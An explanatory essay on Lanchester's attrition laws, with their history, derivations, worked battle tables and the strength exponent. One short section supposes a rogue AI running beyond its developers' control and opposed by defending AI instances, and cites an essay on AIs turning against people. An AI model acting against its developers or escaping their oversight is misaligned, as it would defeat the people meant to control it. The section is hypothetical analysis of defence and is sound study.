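# Lanchester's laws and when numerical superiority compounds in conflict

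## The question Lanchester asked and the vocabulary of attrition models

Lanchester's laws are short mathematical models of how two forces wear each other down in a fight. They address whether a side with twice as many equally good units is twice as strong or four times as strong. One practical measure of strength is how much better each of the smaller side's units would have to be to make the fight even. If they would have to be twice as good, the larger side is twice as strong; if four times as good, it is four times as strong, which is the square of its numerical advantage.

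How much a numerical advantage matters depends on how the two sides fight. Doubling a side's numbers multiplies its fighting strength by four under the square law, which applies when every unit can pick out a live enemy and fire at it. It multiplies that strength by two under the linear law, which applies to duels and to blind fire into an area. Military analysts have built the equations into large combat simulations and used them to study what forces an army needs. Kress (2020) notes in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* that other researchers have applied them to biology, advertising and video games.

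### Lanchester and Osipov

Frederick Lanchester was a British engineer and a pioneer of the country's car industry, but his main interest was aviation and the theory of flight, according to Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006). Between September and December 1914, he published a series of articles on military aircraft in the journal *Engineering*, which became the book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Its fifth chapter, first published on 2 October 1914, contains what he called the n-square law. He introduced the law as a digression, to explain why commanders value concentration, the gathering of their strength at one point.

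Lanchester's explanation starts from how a fighter protects himself. A swordsman can parry a blow, but a rifleman's only protection is to shoot the enemy first, and a comrade's shot protects him as well as his own does. A general who brought twice as many swordsmen as the enemy to one part of the field still had only about as many men fighting as the enemy did, because one man usually faced one man. With rifles, the extra men fire too, and each man on the smaller side comes under heavier fire than he can return. Lanchester admitted that he had stated the contrast in extreme terms. Archers could concentrate their shooting to some extent, and a large army could always benefit from its numbers once the other side broke and ran.

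Lanchester expected the law to show most clearly in the air, where aircraft can attack from above and below as well as from every side, and predicted it would operate there "with almost mathematical precision".

In Russia, M. Osipov reached the same equations in five articles published in the military journal *Voenniy Sbornik* between June and October 1915. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm later translated them into English as Osipov (1995), *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*. The translators found almost nothing about him, not even his full first name. He disclaimed any practical military experience, but he knew the field regulations and was skilled in mathematics and statistics. They wonder whether he was a young scholar turned officer, writing in haste before his unit left for the front. They believe he worked independently of Lanchester, because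 he claims priority in his preface and cites no earlier work on the subject. However, this evidence comes only from Osipov's own text, and Lanchester's chapter had already been in print for eight months. Osipov's articles contain much that Lanchester's do not, including explicit formulas for how many men each side has left at any moment and a statistical test against real battles.

Lanchester reasoned from weapons, whereas Osipov began with a list of 38 battles, from Austerlitz in 1805 to Mukden in 1905. The larger army had won 28 of them. It had suffered fewer casualties than the smaller army in 21, more in 14 and equal casualties in three. If losses grew with the number of men exposed to fire, the larger armies should usually have lost more men, and Osipov looked for a rule that would explain why they had not.

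Neither Lanchester nor Osipov was quite the first. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer, won the US Naval Institute's prize for 1905 with his essay "American Naval Policy", and *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, a letter to an operations research journal, credits him with anticipating the n-square law by at least ten years. Another American officer, Jehu Valentine Chase, had obtained similar results with calculus in a 1902 staff paper, which stayed secret until 1972. The laws are usually named after Lanchester, at least in English. Russian authors also use the name Osipov-Lanchester equations, as in Shumov and Korepanov's *Mathematical models of combat and military operations* (2020), and Slavík and Švígler's *Optimal Allocation in Combat Models with Multiple Battlefields* (2026) credits both men.

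### Units, kill rates and parity

A unit is whatever the two sides count. Lanchester counted men on land, capital ships at sea and aircraft in the air. Force size is the number of units a side has, written B for Blue and R for Red, with B₀ and R₀ for the starting numbers. The kill rate, written b for Blue's units and r for Red's, is the number of enemy units one unit destroys or puts out of the fight per unit of time. Attrition is the gradual loss of units to enemy action.

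MacKay (2005) shows in *Lanchester combat models* that under aimed fire, counting soldiers individually or in sections of ten makes no difference to who wins. Counting Blue in tens divides its force size by ten, but it also multiplies each unit's kill rate by ten and makes each unit take ten times as long to destroy, and these changes offset one another. They no longer do so if ten men fight better as a group than they would singly, for instance by guarding each other's backs. Some analysts weight a tank as, say, thirty soldiers and add it to the headcount, so that 1,000 troops with 20 tanks become 1,600 units. MacKay rejects this because the model is meant to keep numbers separate from effectiveness, and squaring the combined total squares the tanks' effectiveness as well as their number.

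An attrition model uses these quantities in two differential equations, one for each side. A differential equation gives the rate at which something is changing at a given moment, based on how things stand at that moment. For aimed fire, Blue loses units at a rate equal to the number of Red units still fighting multiplied by Red's kill rate. Red's equation is the same with the sides exchanged. The two equations have to be solved together, because every unit Red loses is one fewer firing at Blue.

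Osipov worked through an example by hand before he brought in any calculus. One side has 1,000 riflemen, the other 800, and each man removes 0.04 of an enemy per unit of time, or one enemy in 25 units of time. With the larger side as Blue, the first steps go like this:

| Unit of time | Blue at start | Red at start | Blue's loss | Red's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 32 | 40 |
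| 2 | 968 | 760 | 30 | 39 |
| 3 | 938 | 721 | 29 | 38 |

Losses on both sides shrink because each side has fewer men firing. But Red's loss grows as a share of its remaining men, from 5 per cent to nearly 5.3, while Blue's share falls from 3.2 per cent to 3.1. After five units of time Blue has 856 men and Red 612, and Blue's lead, which began at 1.25 to 1, has become 1.4 to 1. This growth of a numerical advantage during the fight is called compounding. It happens because the larger side loses a smaller share of its men and so keeps more of its firepower.

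The table is slightly inaccurate because it holds each side's fire constant for a whole unit of time before subtracting the dead. Osipov repeated the calculation with steps a quarter as long and got nearly the same figures. As the steps approach zero, the calculation becomes the differential equations, whose exact solution after five units of time is 859 men against 615.

Lanchester illustrated an even fight with 500 Blue soldiers carrying magazine rifles against 1,000 Red soldiers carrying slower single-loading ones. After a while Blue has lost 100 men and Red 200. Blue still has half of Red's numbers, so Lanchester called the two forces equal in strength. By a rough calculation from his figures, Red removed one enemy for every ten of its men firing and Blue removed four for every ten, so Blue needed four times Red's kill rate to match a force twice its size.

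The parity condition puts this in general form, as the equation between the two sides' numbers and kill rates at which neither wins. Under the square law it is bB₀² = rR₀². Under the linear law it is bB₀ = rR₀, and Blue's 500 would have needed only twice Red's kill rate. The main question in this subject is the value of the strength exponent, the power to which force size is raised when strengths are compared, which is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law.

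### What the equations leave out

The equations contain two force sizes, two kill rates and time. Anything else about a battle must be reflected in the kill rates or left out. The model is deliberately small. MacKay grants that a large simulation will predict better if its many assumptions are correct, but a small model lets us see which assumption produces which result.

The first omission that troubled people was morale. Lanchester expected readers to say that it was ridiculous to calculate anything while morale, leadership and the chances of war remained unknown. He replied that military staffs and newspapers already compared the numbers on each side, and that this was a calculation too, one that treats strength as proportional to force size. That is a good answer to someone who counts ships but refuses to calculate further, though it is less convincing to someone who thinks morale matters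 far more than numbers. Tolstoy leaned that way in *War and Peace*, in a passage that Osipov's translators quote. He reasoned that if ten men kill or capture fifteen while losing four, something must make those four equal to the fifteen, and he wanted science to find out what this "spirit of an army" was. (His formula multiplies spirit by mass, so strength is still proportional to numbers.) After a century of modelling, Shumov and Korepanov still complain that models of combat do not fully take morale into account.

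Osipov had a different defence. He conceded that morale, skill, weapons or terrain may matter more than numbers in any single battle. Over many battles, though, these factors sometimes favour the larger army and sometimes the smaller, so they tend to cancel and leave mainly the effect of numbers. This argument holds only if the other factors are unrelated to army size. If small armies accept battle mostly when they hold good ground, the effect of terrain does not cancel. Osipov removed the most obvious cases by excluding battles in which one side had a fortress or strong entrenchments, but milder cases must remain in his list.

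The basic equations also leave out manoeuvre. They assume that every surviving unit fights all the time, so no one holds a reserve, moves round a flank or waits for dark. A commander's skill can still matter a great deal, because it decides which units fight each other, and the equations apply only after that. MacKay gives the example of Hannibal at Cannae, who kept a larger enemy from bringing all its men into the fight.

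The equations also leave out supply. They keep kill rates constant, which assumes that troops never tire or run short of ammunition. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes the basic model as two isolated sides without reinforcements. The equations run until one side is wiped out, whereas real armies break off much sooner. Osipov knew this and estimated from historical evidence that a side abandons the field at roughly 20 per cent casualties, though his translators note that later research has discredited the idea of a fixed breaking point.

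Finally, the equations treat losses as a smooth average that can include fractions of a man, although soldiers in a real fight fall one at a time and unpredictably. The difference is small for large forces, but Lanchester pointed out that the law does not hold rigidly when numbers are low. Probabilistic versions exist for such cases, but they require more computation.

### The same question about AI

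A developer that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, and each copy, or instance, can do computer work that would otherwise need a person. The number of copies could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. It argues that if AI systems turned against people, the outcome would depend on the "total number and resources" of each side.

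That reasoning can also favour the defence. Suppose that legitimate organisations hold most of the world's computing power, and that the AI instances they can assign to finding and stopping attackers form a defender workforce. Their opponent is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of its developers and operators and runs on machines they do not control. This case is hypothetical, as is the one in the Cold Takes essay, which assumes hostile AIs and considers only what would follow. Research on AI in cyber conflict, including *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), has mostly examined whether AI will make attack easier relative to defence. In Lanchester's terms that is largely a question about kill rates, which may change over time, since *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) expects attacking and defending agents to keep adapting to each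 other. The question here is whether the defenders' numerical advantage counts in direct proportion or is squared. If defenders run ten instances for every one that the rogue AI runs, each rogue instance would have to be ten times as effective as a defending one to hold its own if the advantage is proportional, and a hundred times as effective if it is squared.

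## The square law: why numbers compound under aimed fire

The square law follows from two short equations, the ones behind Osipov's worked example of 1,000 riflemen against 800. With B and R for the numbers still fighting, and b and r for their kill rates, they are:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Here dB/dt is the rate at which Blue's force size is changing, and the minus sign shows that it is falling. Blue's own numbers do not appear in its equation, so its losses do not depend on how many units it has. A Red rifleman who can see his enemies shoots at one man until that man falls, then at another, and he hits enemies at the same rate whether he faces 100 or 1,000.

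### From the equations to the square

To find out who wins, multiply the first equation by bB and the second by rR. The right-hand sides become identical:

bB · dB/dt = −brBR

rR · dR/dt = −brBR

The left-hand sides must therefore be equal too. By the chain rule of calculus, B² changes at the rate 2B · dB/dt, and R² at the rate 2R · dR/dt. Doubling both lines then shows that bB² and rR² fall at exactly the same rate, 2brBR, so the difference between them never changes:

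bB² − rR² = bB₀² − rR₀²

bB² can be treated as Blue's fighting strength and rR² as Red's. At every moment the two sides lose equal amounts of strength, whatever their sizes, so the ratio between unequal strengths grows and the stronger side's advantage compounds. If Blue starts with a strength of 4 and Red with 1, then by the time Red is down to 0.5, Blue is down to 3.5. The gap is still 3, but Blue's strength has gone from four times Red's to seven times.

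Under the parity condition, bB₀² = rR₀², the two strengths start equal and their difference stays zero. The two forces then shrink by the same percentage in each unit of time, so their ratio stays constant. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, define parity as mutual annihilation. They note that from any other starting point, the ratio of strengths moves steadily further from one, because the winning side is increasingly "ganging up" on a depleted opponent.

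The number of survivors comes from the same equation. If Blue is the stronger side, the fight ends when R reaches zero, and what remains of Blue is

B = √(B₀² − (r/b)R₀²)

If 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 500 Red soldiers with equal kill rates until Red is destroyed, the formula gives the number of Blue survivors as the square root of 1,000,000 − 250,000, or about 866. Blue loses about 134 soldiers to destroy a force of 500.

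Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, write out the solution for any moment during the battle. When both sides have the same kill rate k, Blue's number at time t is B₀ cosh(kt) − R₀ sinh(kt), and Red's is the same with B₀ and R₀ exchanged. (Cosh and sinh are the hyperbolic counterparts of cosine and sine.) With Osipov's kill rate of 0.04, the fight runs as follows:

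| Time | Blue | Red | Blue per Red | Blue's loss since last row | Red's loss since last row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 2.0 | – | – |
| 3 | 947 | 383 | 2.5 | 53 | 117 |
| 6 | 908 | 272 | 3.3 | 39 | 111 |
| 9 | 882 | 165 | 5.3 | 26 | 107 |
| 12 | 868 | 60 | 14.5 | 14 | 105 |
| 13.7 | 866 | 0 | – | 2 | 60 |

Red loses men almost as fast in time units 10 to 12 as in units 1 to 3, because Blue still has most of its men. Blue's losses drop by about three quarters between the same two periods. Blue loses 46 men while killing the first 100 Red soldiers and six while killing the last 100.

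The kill rates affect the outcome only through their ratio. If both sides' weapons were ten times as deadly, the battle would take a tenth of the time, but Blue would still finish with 866 men.

A side that wins with only a narrow advantage loses many more soldiers. Against 900 Red soldiers, Blue's 1,000 still win, but only 436 of them survive. Atkinson and colleagues point out that a commander might refuse a battle that the equations show he would win, because his casualties would be too high.

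Real armies break off early, and Atkinson and colleagues add a withdrawal point to the model. Their formulas imply that if both sides give up after losing the same fraction of their men, the parity condition is unchanged, but the advantage has less time to grow. If Red's 500 quit on reaching 400, Blue still has 954 of its 1,000, and the ratio has risen only from 2 to 2.4. The parity condition does change when one side is willing to take heavier losses than the other. If Blue's 1,000 will leave after losing 200 men while Red will fight to the end, 600 Red soldiers are enough for an even fight at equal kill rates.

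### What the equations need

Atkinson and colleagues say the square law applies when every unit on both sides is in action, aims its fire, knows when it has put its target out of the fight, and can quickly find another. Liang and colleagues add that neither side receives reinforcements. The equations also assume that both sides lose units gradually, so that each side's fire reduces the other's.

The square law overstates a force's fire if some of its men cannot reach the enemy. If Blue has room for only 500 of its 1,000 men in the front line and replaces each man who falls from the rear, while all 500 of Red's men can fire, Blue still wins. But it loses 250 men instead of 134, because the men waiting in the rear do not add to its fire. Crowding must eventually occur even without a narrow front. At time 12 in the table, more than 14 Blue soldiers are shooting at each remaining Red soldier,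 and the calculation counts them all at the full kill rate, though some would surely have no clear shot. The last stages of a square-law calculation are therefore the least believable, but by then the result is no longer in doubt.

Aimed fire matters because it keeps a shooter's kill rate steady as the enemy thins out. Gunners who shell a wood without seeing who is in it hit fewer men when fewer are there. The winning side becomes less efficient as it pulls ahead, which counteracts the compounding. When both sides use unaimed fire, the linear law replaces the square law.

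Missing damage assessment, the knowledge of which targets are already out of action, has a milder effect, at least when only one side lacks it. Atkinson and colleagues work through a case in which Blue knows where all of Red's men were at the start but never learns which of them it has hit, so it keeps firing at all of them. Red can tell which of Blue's men it has hit. Blue wastes almost no shots early on, but by the time half of Red's men are down, it is wasting half its shots. Over the whole battle the effect is the same as halving Blue's kill rate, so Blue needs either twice the kill rate or about 41 per cent more men to make up for it. In the running example Blue finishes with 707 men instead of 866. Blue's fighting strength is still proportional to the square of its starting numbers.

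The square law still holds when soldiers have to search for each target, as long as the search always takes the same time. A soldier who needs one minute to find a man and one to hit him has half the kill rate of a soldier who finds his targets at once, and the equations hold with that lower rate. They stop holding when the search takes longer as targets become scarcer. If it takes one minute to find one of 500 men, it might take five to find one of 100, and the soldier who was removing an enemy every two minutes now needs six. His side kills more slowly as the enemy's numbers fall, much as it would if he were firing into an area without aiming at individual men.

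The easiest condition to forget is that both sides must suffer losses gradually, because we already assume it when we picture two armies shooting at each other. Blue's advantage grows because each enemy it kills can no longer fire back. If Blue's kills don't reduce its own losses, its numbers may still be useful, but their advantage doesn't compound.

Numerical superiority may not compound when both sides fire at once. Suppose ten warships face five, each ship carries enough missiles to sink two others, and both fleets launch everything in the same minute. The five ships' missiles sink all ten opponents, and the ten ships' missiles sink all five with plenty to spare. Sinking a ship does not stop the missiles it has already launched, so the larger fleet gains nothing from its five extra ships. If the same ships had exchanged gunfire over an afternoon, the larger fleet would have silenced some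 of the enemy's guns before they could do their full damage.

The square law can also fail because only one side takes losses. Hunters culling a herd of deer may aim carefully, know when an animal is down and find the next one quickly, but the deer do not shoot back. Twice as many hunters finish in half the time, and the deer eat half as much of the farmer's crop in the meantime. The benefit is only proportional to the number of hunters because killing deer sooner does not save any hunters. In the equations, if B stays at B₀, Red's losses run at a constant rate bB₀, and removing all of Red takes time R₀/(bB₀), in which both initial force sizes appear only to the first power.

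### Trading quality for quantity

The parity condition means that a side facing three times its number needs nine times the kill rate to match its enemy. It has a third as many units firing, and each one lasts about a third as long because three enemies are firing at it. Each unit therefore fires a third as many shots before it falls, and the side as a whole does a ninth of the damage.

Part of the factor of nine can come from Red's units being harder to kill. A kill rate depends on the target as well as the shooter, so armour, speed or good cover on Red's side reduces Blue's kill rate b. If a Red unit is three times as deadly as a Blue one and three times as hard to kill, r is nine times b, and Red can fight evenly when outnumbered three to one.

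Atkinson and colleagues show that, for small changes, a given percentage increase in numbers is worth about twice the same percentage increase in kill rate. Adding 5 per cent to a force does about as much good as making every unit in it 10 per cent more effective. The square law also makes expensive equipment hard to justify. If one aircraft costs twice as much as another, the same budget buys half as many, and each must have four times the kill rate to be worth the money. This is one reason why the law interests people who argue for large numbers of cheap, unmanned weapons.

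*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND Corporation report by Burdette and colleagues, treats quantity against quality as one of its four competitions. Its example is from the last months of the Second World War in Europe, when Germany had the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, and the Americans had the propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a journalistic account of the report, the RAND analysts put the jet's advantage in lethality at roughly nine to one and calculate that three Mustangs for every jet would have cancelled it. They suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

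ScienceBlog also describes a future battle in which 950 cheap drones meet 300 superior autonomous fighters and win "every time". With the same ninefold advantage for the fighters, 900 drones would be exactly at parity, and both sides would wear each other down to nothing. Adding 50 drones, an increase of less than 6 per cent, leaves 304 flying at the end. But the drones' margin is thin, so "every time" is too strong. If individual kills come at random around the average rates, the drones would win about nine battles in ten, by a rough calculation.

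ScienceBlog reports a RAND estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the crewed jet's quality advantage is at most nine to one, three robots can match it under the square law, at about 64 per cent of its price. Under the linear law it would take nine robots, at nearly twice the price of the jet. So the argument for buying numbers depends heavily on whether air combat follows the square law.

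### Does the kill rate itself depend on numbers?

ScienceBlog explains the figure of nine as nine enemy aircraft killed for every one lost, but that is an exchange ratio, not a kill rate. An exchange ratio compares the two sides' losses, and it changes with their numbers even when every unit is equally good. In the battle of 1,000 against 500, Blue kills 3.7 men for each one it loses. Someone who saw only the casualty lists might conclude that Blue's soldiers were nearly four times as good as Red's, although their kill rates are identical.

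Under the square law, the number of Blue units lost for each Red unit lost at any moment is rR/(bB), so the ratio of kill rates, r/b, is the exchange ratio multiplied by B/R. With the jets as Red, if they shot down nine Mustangs for each loss in evenly matched fights, their kill rate was nine times the Mustangs', and three Mustangs per jet would have been enough. If they did it while outnumbered three to one, their kill rate was 27 times the Mustangs', and the Americans would have needed 5.2 Mustangs per jet.

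The jets were usually outnumbered, often by far more than that. On 18 March 1945 they met an American raid on Berlin that included more than 1,220 bombers, according to Zimmer's account for the Warfare History Network. The other figures for that day come from a weaker source, a passage that Pumpkin (2025) quoted on a firearms forum. It lists 37 jets against 632 escorting fighters, or about 17 fighters to each jet. At those odds, an exchange ratio of nine would imply that a jet's kill rate was about 150 times that of an escort fighter, and the Americans would have needed to outnumber the jets 12 to one.

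That figure is not credible. The 632 fighters did not all fight at the same time. American escorts worked in relays, and on an earlier raid, on 6 March 1944, only about 140 were with the bombers at any one time, fewer than one in six of the fighter sorties flown that day. The jets were also hunting bombers. Of the 13 aircraft they shot down on 18 March, by the forum's account, 12 were bombers and one was a fighter. One fighter is far too little evidence to estimate how quickly an Me 262 could destroy Mustangs.

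A deeper form of the objection is that the kill rate may itself change with numbers, however carefully someone measures it. More Mustangs give a jet pilot more targets. If his kill rate rose in direct proportion, each additional Mustang would add a target as well as a set of guns, and the Mustangs' strength would no longer grow with the square of their numbers. But more Mustangs also force him to spend more time evading, which lowers his kill rate and makes numbers count for even more than they do under the square law. The equations cannot determine which effect was stronger in the air combat of 1945.

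Analysts can test whether the trade between quality and quantity holds by measuring each side's kill rate separately in fights at different odds. A side's kill rate is the losses it inflicted divided by the time its own units spent in combat. Kills per sortie are a rough substitute. If the kill rates stay about the same, the trade holds as stated. If they change with the odds, no single figure, whether nine or 27, is correct for the parity condition.

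## The linear laws and the general test for compounding

Under the square law, a larger force pays less and less for each enemy it removes. Lanchester also described two kinds of fighting in which the price never changes: hand-to-hand combat and fire into an area. If every Red unit costs Blue the same number of units from the start of the fight to its end, the two sides' losses stay in a fixed proportion:

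b(B₀ − B) = r(R₀ − R)

Under the linear law, two sides with equal kill rates lose the same number of units, so the larger side still wins but its advantage does not compound. If 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 500 Red soldiers until no Red soldiers remain, Blue loses 500 and has 500 left. Under the square law, Blue would have 866 left.

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* lists the two cases separately, as the First and Second Linear Laws, because they start from different equations.

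### Duels

Picture a front with room for 100 pairs of swordsmen. Each man fights the one opposite him, and when he falls, another steps up from behind. With n duels under way at any moment, the equations are:

dB/dt = −rn

dR/dt = −bn

Neither side's total numbers appear in the equations, because the men waiting behind the line are neither fighting nor in danger. Dividing the first equation by the second removes n and time, leaving dB/dR = r/b. Blue therefore loses r/b men for each man Red loses, and adding up those losses over the whole fight gives the linear law. Blue's extra 500 men let it keep fighting after Red has run out of replacements, but they don't help the men at the front.

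In these equations, b is the rate at which a Blue fighter kills the one man in front of him. If a fighter's chances do not change as the duel goes on, Blue wins b/(b + r) of the duels. A force outnumbered two to one breaks even if its men win two duels out of three. Under the square law, it would need four times the enemy's kill rate to break even, which in single combat would mean winning four duels out of five.

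The front cannot stay full to the end, because once Red has fewer than 100 men, there can be no more duels than Red men left. *Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2016) describes a version, drawn from research on fighting ants, in which the number of duels always equals the size of the smaller side. Having fewer duels slows the last part of the fight but does not change the losses, since n cancels whatever its value.

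The result changes if the spare Blue men gang up on the remaining Reds. Lanchester admitted in a footnote that this would happen to the last few men. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) combines both kinds of fighting in one model by letting a side's total fire grow with its numbers at first and then level off. Small groups follow the square law because everyone can attack everyone, while very large groups follow the linear law, as if they were fighting one-on-one.

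### Unaimed fire

When both sides fire into an area, nobody has to wait for a turn. Every unit fires all the time, but at a place rather than at a particular enemy. Fowler (1995), in *De Physica Belli*, an introduction to attrition theory published for the US Army's missile command, works out the kill rate from the shells themselves. Suppose that Red's R units lie scattered evenly over an area L, that a shell kills everyone within a smaller area d, and that each Blue gun fires m shells per unit of time. An average shell then kills dR/L Red units, and each gun kills mdR/L per unit of time. If b stands for md/L, and r for the same quantity on the other side, the equations are:

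dB/dt = −rRB

dR/dt = −bBR

Both right-hand sides contain the product of the two force sizes, so dividing one equation by the other cancels that product and again leaves r/b, which gives the linear law.

Blue's larger force now helps Red as well as Blue, because it gives Red's shells more targets to hit. To compare this with Osipov's riflemen, let each gun on either side remove 0.00008 enemies per unit of time for every enemy present. A Blue gun facing 500 Red units then removes 0.04 of them per unit of time, which was Osipov's figure, while a Red gun facing 1,000 Blue units removes 0.08. Red has half as many guns, but each does twice as much damage, so both sides begin by losing 40 units per unit of time.

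*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives formulas for each side's numbers at any moment, from which the fight runs as follows:

| Time | Blue | Red | Blue minus Red | Blue per Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 752 | 252 | 500 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 645 | 145 | 500 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 556 | 56 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 80 | 510 | 10 | 500 | 49 |

The ratio in the last column rises, as it did under the square law, but Blue's advantage does not compound. Blue loses 100 men for every 100 Reds it kills throughout the battle, so its lead stays at 500 men. The ratio rises because subtracting equal numbers from unequal forces always increases the ratio between them. An advantage compounds only if the rising ratio also reduces the larger side's losses per kill, as it does under the square law.

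The fight also lasts much longer. Ten Reds are still alive at time 80, whereas aimed fire would have killed them all before time 14. Slavík and Švígler note that in these equations neither side reaches zero in finite time, because the last few targets become so hard to hit.

Atkinson and colleagues warn that b and r now mean kill rates per unit of time *and per enemy unit*, so Osipov's 0.04 cannot go straight into these equations. The rates also depend on how much ground the enemy occupies, which doesn't matter in a duel. If Red spreads out over twice the area, it halves b, which helps Red as much as doubling its numbers. MacKay concludes that a tank force may want to fight from well-dispersed and disguised positions, so that the enemy has to fire without aiming.

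Lanchester gave an example in which the winner depends on which of his two laws applies. A hundred Blue machine-gunners face 1,200 Red riflemen, and each gunner is worth sixteen riflemen. At long range, where both sides can only fire at a stretch of ground, Red loses sixteen men for every gunner it hits, so it runs out of men with 25 gunners still in action. But if the riflemen get close enough for both sides to aim at individuals, the square law applies. Even if Red loses half its men on the way, its remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000, for the gunners. Lanchester concluded that the riflemen must accept almost any losses to get to close range. This was obviously flawed advice for infantry in October 1914, because men crossing open ground would become easy targets well before they could pick out gunners behind cover.

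### The strength exponent

MacKay presents a family of equations, proposed by the analyst Jerome Bracken, that includes all these cases:

dB/dt = −r · R^p · B^q

dR/dt = −b · B^p · R^q

The exponent p describes how a side's losses depend on the number of enemies, and q describes how they depend on its own numbers. If doubling the number of enemies doubles a side's losses per unit of time, p is 1; if the losses stay the same, p is 0. The same goes for q when the side doubles its own numbers.

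Dividing the first equation by the second gives the number of Blue units lost for each Red unit lost:

dB/dR = (r/b) · (R/B)^(p − q)

If p and q are equal, Blue's losses per Red loss stay the same whatever the size of either force. If p is larger than q, Blue loses less per Red loss as its lead over Red grows, so the advantage compounds. If p is smaller than q, Blue loses more per Red loss as its lead grows, so the larger side loses more for each kill than an equal force would.

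To get from prices to total losses, collect the B terms on one side and the R terms on the other:

b · B^(p − q) · dB = r · R^(p − q) · dR

Integrating raises each power by one. With α for 1 + p − q, the result is:

b(B₀^α − B^α) = r(R₀^α − R^α)

The parity condition is bB₀^α = rR₀^α, so α is the strength exponent. (MacKay's paper gives it as 0 for unaimed fire, but that is a slip: p and q are both 1 there, and 1 + 1 − 1 is 1.)

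| Kind of fighting | p | q | Strength exponent | Kill-rate ratio with which 500 match 1,000 | Survivors of 1,000 against 500 equally good units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aimed fire | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 866 |
| Duels along a full front | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 500 |
| Unaimed fire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 500 |
| Losses depend only on a side's own numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the logarithmic law, which Pincombe and colleagues trace to the results of tank trials. It is named for the logarithms that replace powers in the integration when α is 0. Suppose tanks have to cross a gap under enemy fire, and a single gun can hit every tank that shows itself. Doubling the number of tanks that cross doubles the losses, but adding a second gun does not increase them. If both sides fight under these conditions with equal kill rates, they shrink by the same percentage in each unit of time.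 A force of 1,000 facing 500 is down to 500 when its enemy is down to 250, and the ratio stays at two to one until hardly anyone is left. Only the kill rates determine which side shrinks by a larger percentage, so superior numbers give no advantage.

The exponent need not be a whole number. With an exponent of 1.5, Blue would finish with 748 of its 1,000. Analysts who fit these equations to real battles get many different values. Slavík and Švígler also let the two sides have different exponents, which is necessary when one side can aim and the other cannot.

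Different equations with the same strength exponents lead to the same losses, although the fighting may take more or less time. That is why swordsmen and artillery can share a law. It is also why the test can be applied to a kind of conflict Lanchester never imagined, without first deciding which old weapon it resembles. The test compares how much faster the other side loses units when the number of attackers doubles with how much faster it loses them when the number of targets doubles. An advantage in numbers compounds only if doubling the attackers has the larger effect.

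### When finding a target takes most of the time

Aimed weapons are not enough to guarantee the square law, because targets may take longer to find as they become scarcer. Fowler lists aimed fire at hard-to-find targets as one of the conditions for the linear law, and says that most of the literature omits this condition.

Suppose a soldier needs s minutes on average to find a lone enemy on the battlefield. With R enemies scattered across it, he finds one in s/R minutes. He then needs h minutes to hit that enemy, so he removes one every s/R + h minutes. If searching is quick, the total is close to h minutes regardless of R, and the square law holds. If searching takes nearly all his time, his kill rate is close to R/s, which falls in proportion to the number of enemies left. Red's loss rate is then proportional to the product of B and R, as it is under shelling, even though every shot is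 aimed.

Most real cases must lie somewhere between. If both sides search and shoot equally well, their equations are:

dB/dt = −RB/(s + hB)

dR/dt = −BR/(s + hR)

Dividing and integrating as before shows that sB + hB²/2 falls at the same rate as sR + hR²/2. Each side's strength is therefore the sum of a linear part, which comes from searching, and a squared part, which comes from shooting.

Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 500 Red, and each soldier needs one minute to hit a target once he has found it. The number of Blue survivors then depends on how long it takes to find targets. If a Blue soldier at first needs one minute to find one of the 500 Reds, Blue finishes with 725 men. If he at first needs nine minutes, Blue finishes with 550, not far above the 500 under the linear law. In these equations, q is the share of a shooter's time spent searching. When he spends nine minutes of every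 ten searching, q is 0.9 and the strength exponent is about 1.1. That share rises as targets become scarcer, so a fight can begin near the square law and end near the linear law.

Pincombe and colleagues reach a similar result by limiting how far each soldier can see. If a soldier can see a fraction v of the battlefield, the chance that none of R scattered enemies is in view is (1 − v)^R. Only soldiers with at least one enemy in view can fire. Applied to 1,000 against 500, with equal kill rates, their equations give:

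| Share of the battlefield each soldier sees | Blue soldiers with a target at the start | Red soldiers with a target at the start | Blue survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 993 | 500 | 847 |
| 0.1% | 394 | 316 | 612 |
| 0.01% | 49 | 48 | 512 |

In the bottom row, Blue has twice as many men as Red but almost exactly the same number firing. A Red soldier is about twice as likely as a Blue soldier to have someone to shoot at, because there are twice as many Blue soldiers to see.

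How closely a fight follows the square law depends on how many enemies each soldier can see on average. Pincombe and colleagues estimate that the law is accurate to within about 1 per cent if that number is at least 4.6, and to within 10 per cent if it is at least 2.3. Against 100 enemies, each soldier would have to see nearly 5 per cent of the battlefield to meet the 1 per cent standard. Adding men to a battlefield of fixed size therefore moves the fight towards the square law, until crowding starts to reverse this effect. If the battlefield grows along with the armies, the fight can stay close to the linear law however large they become.

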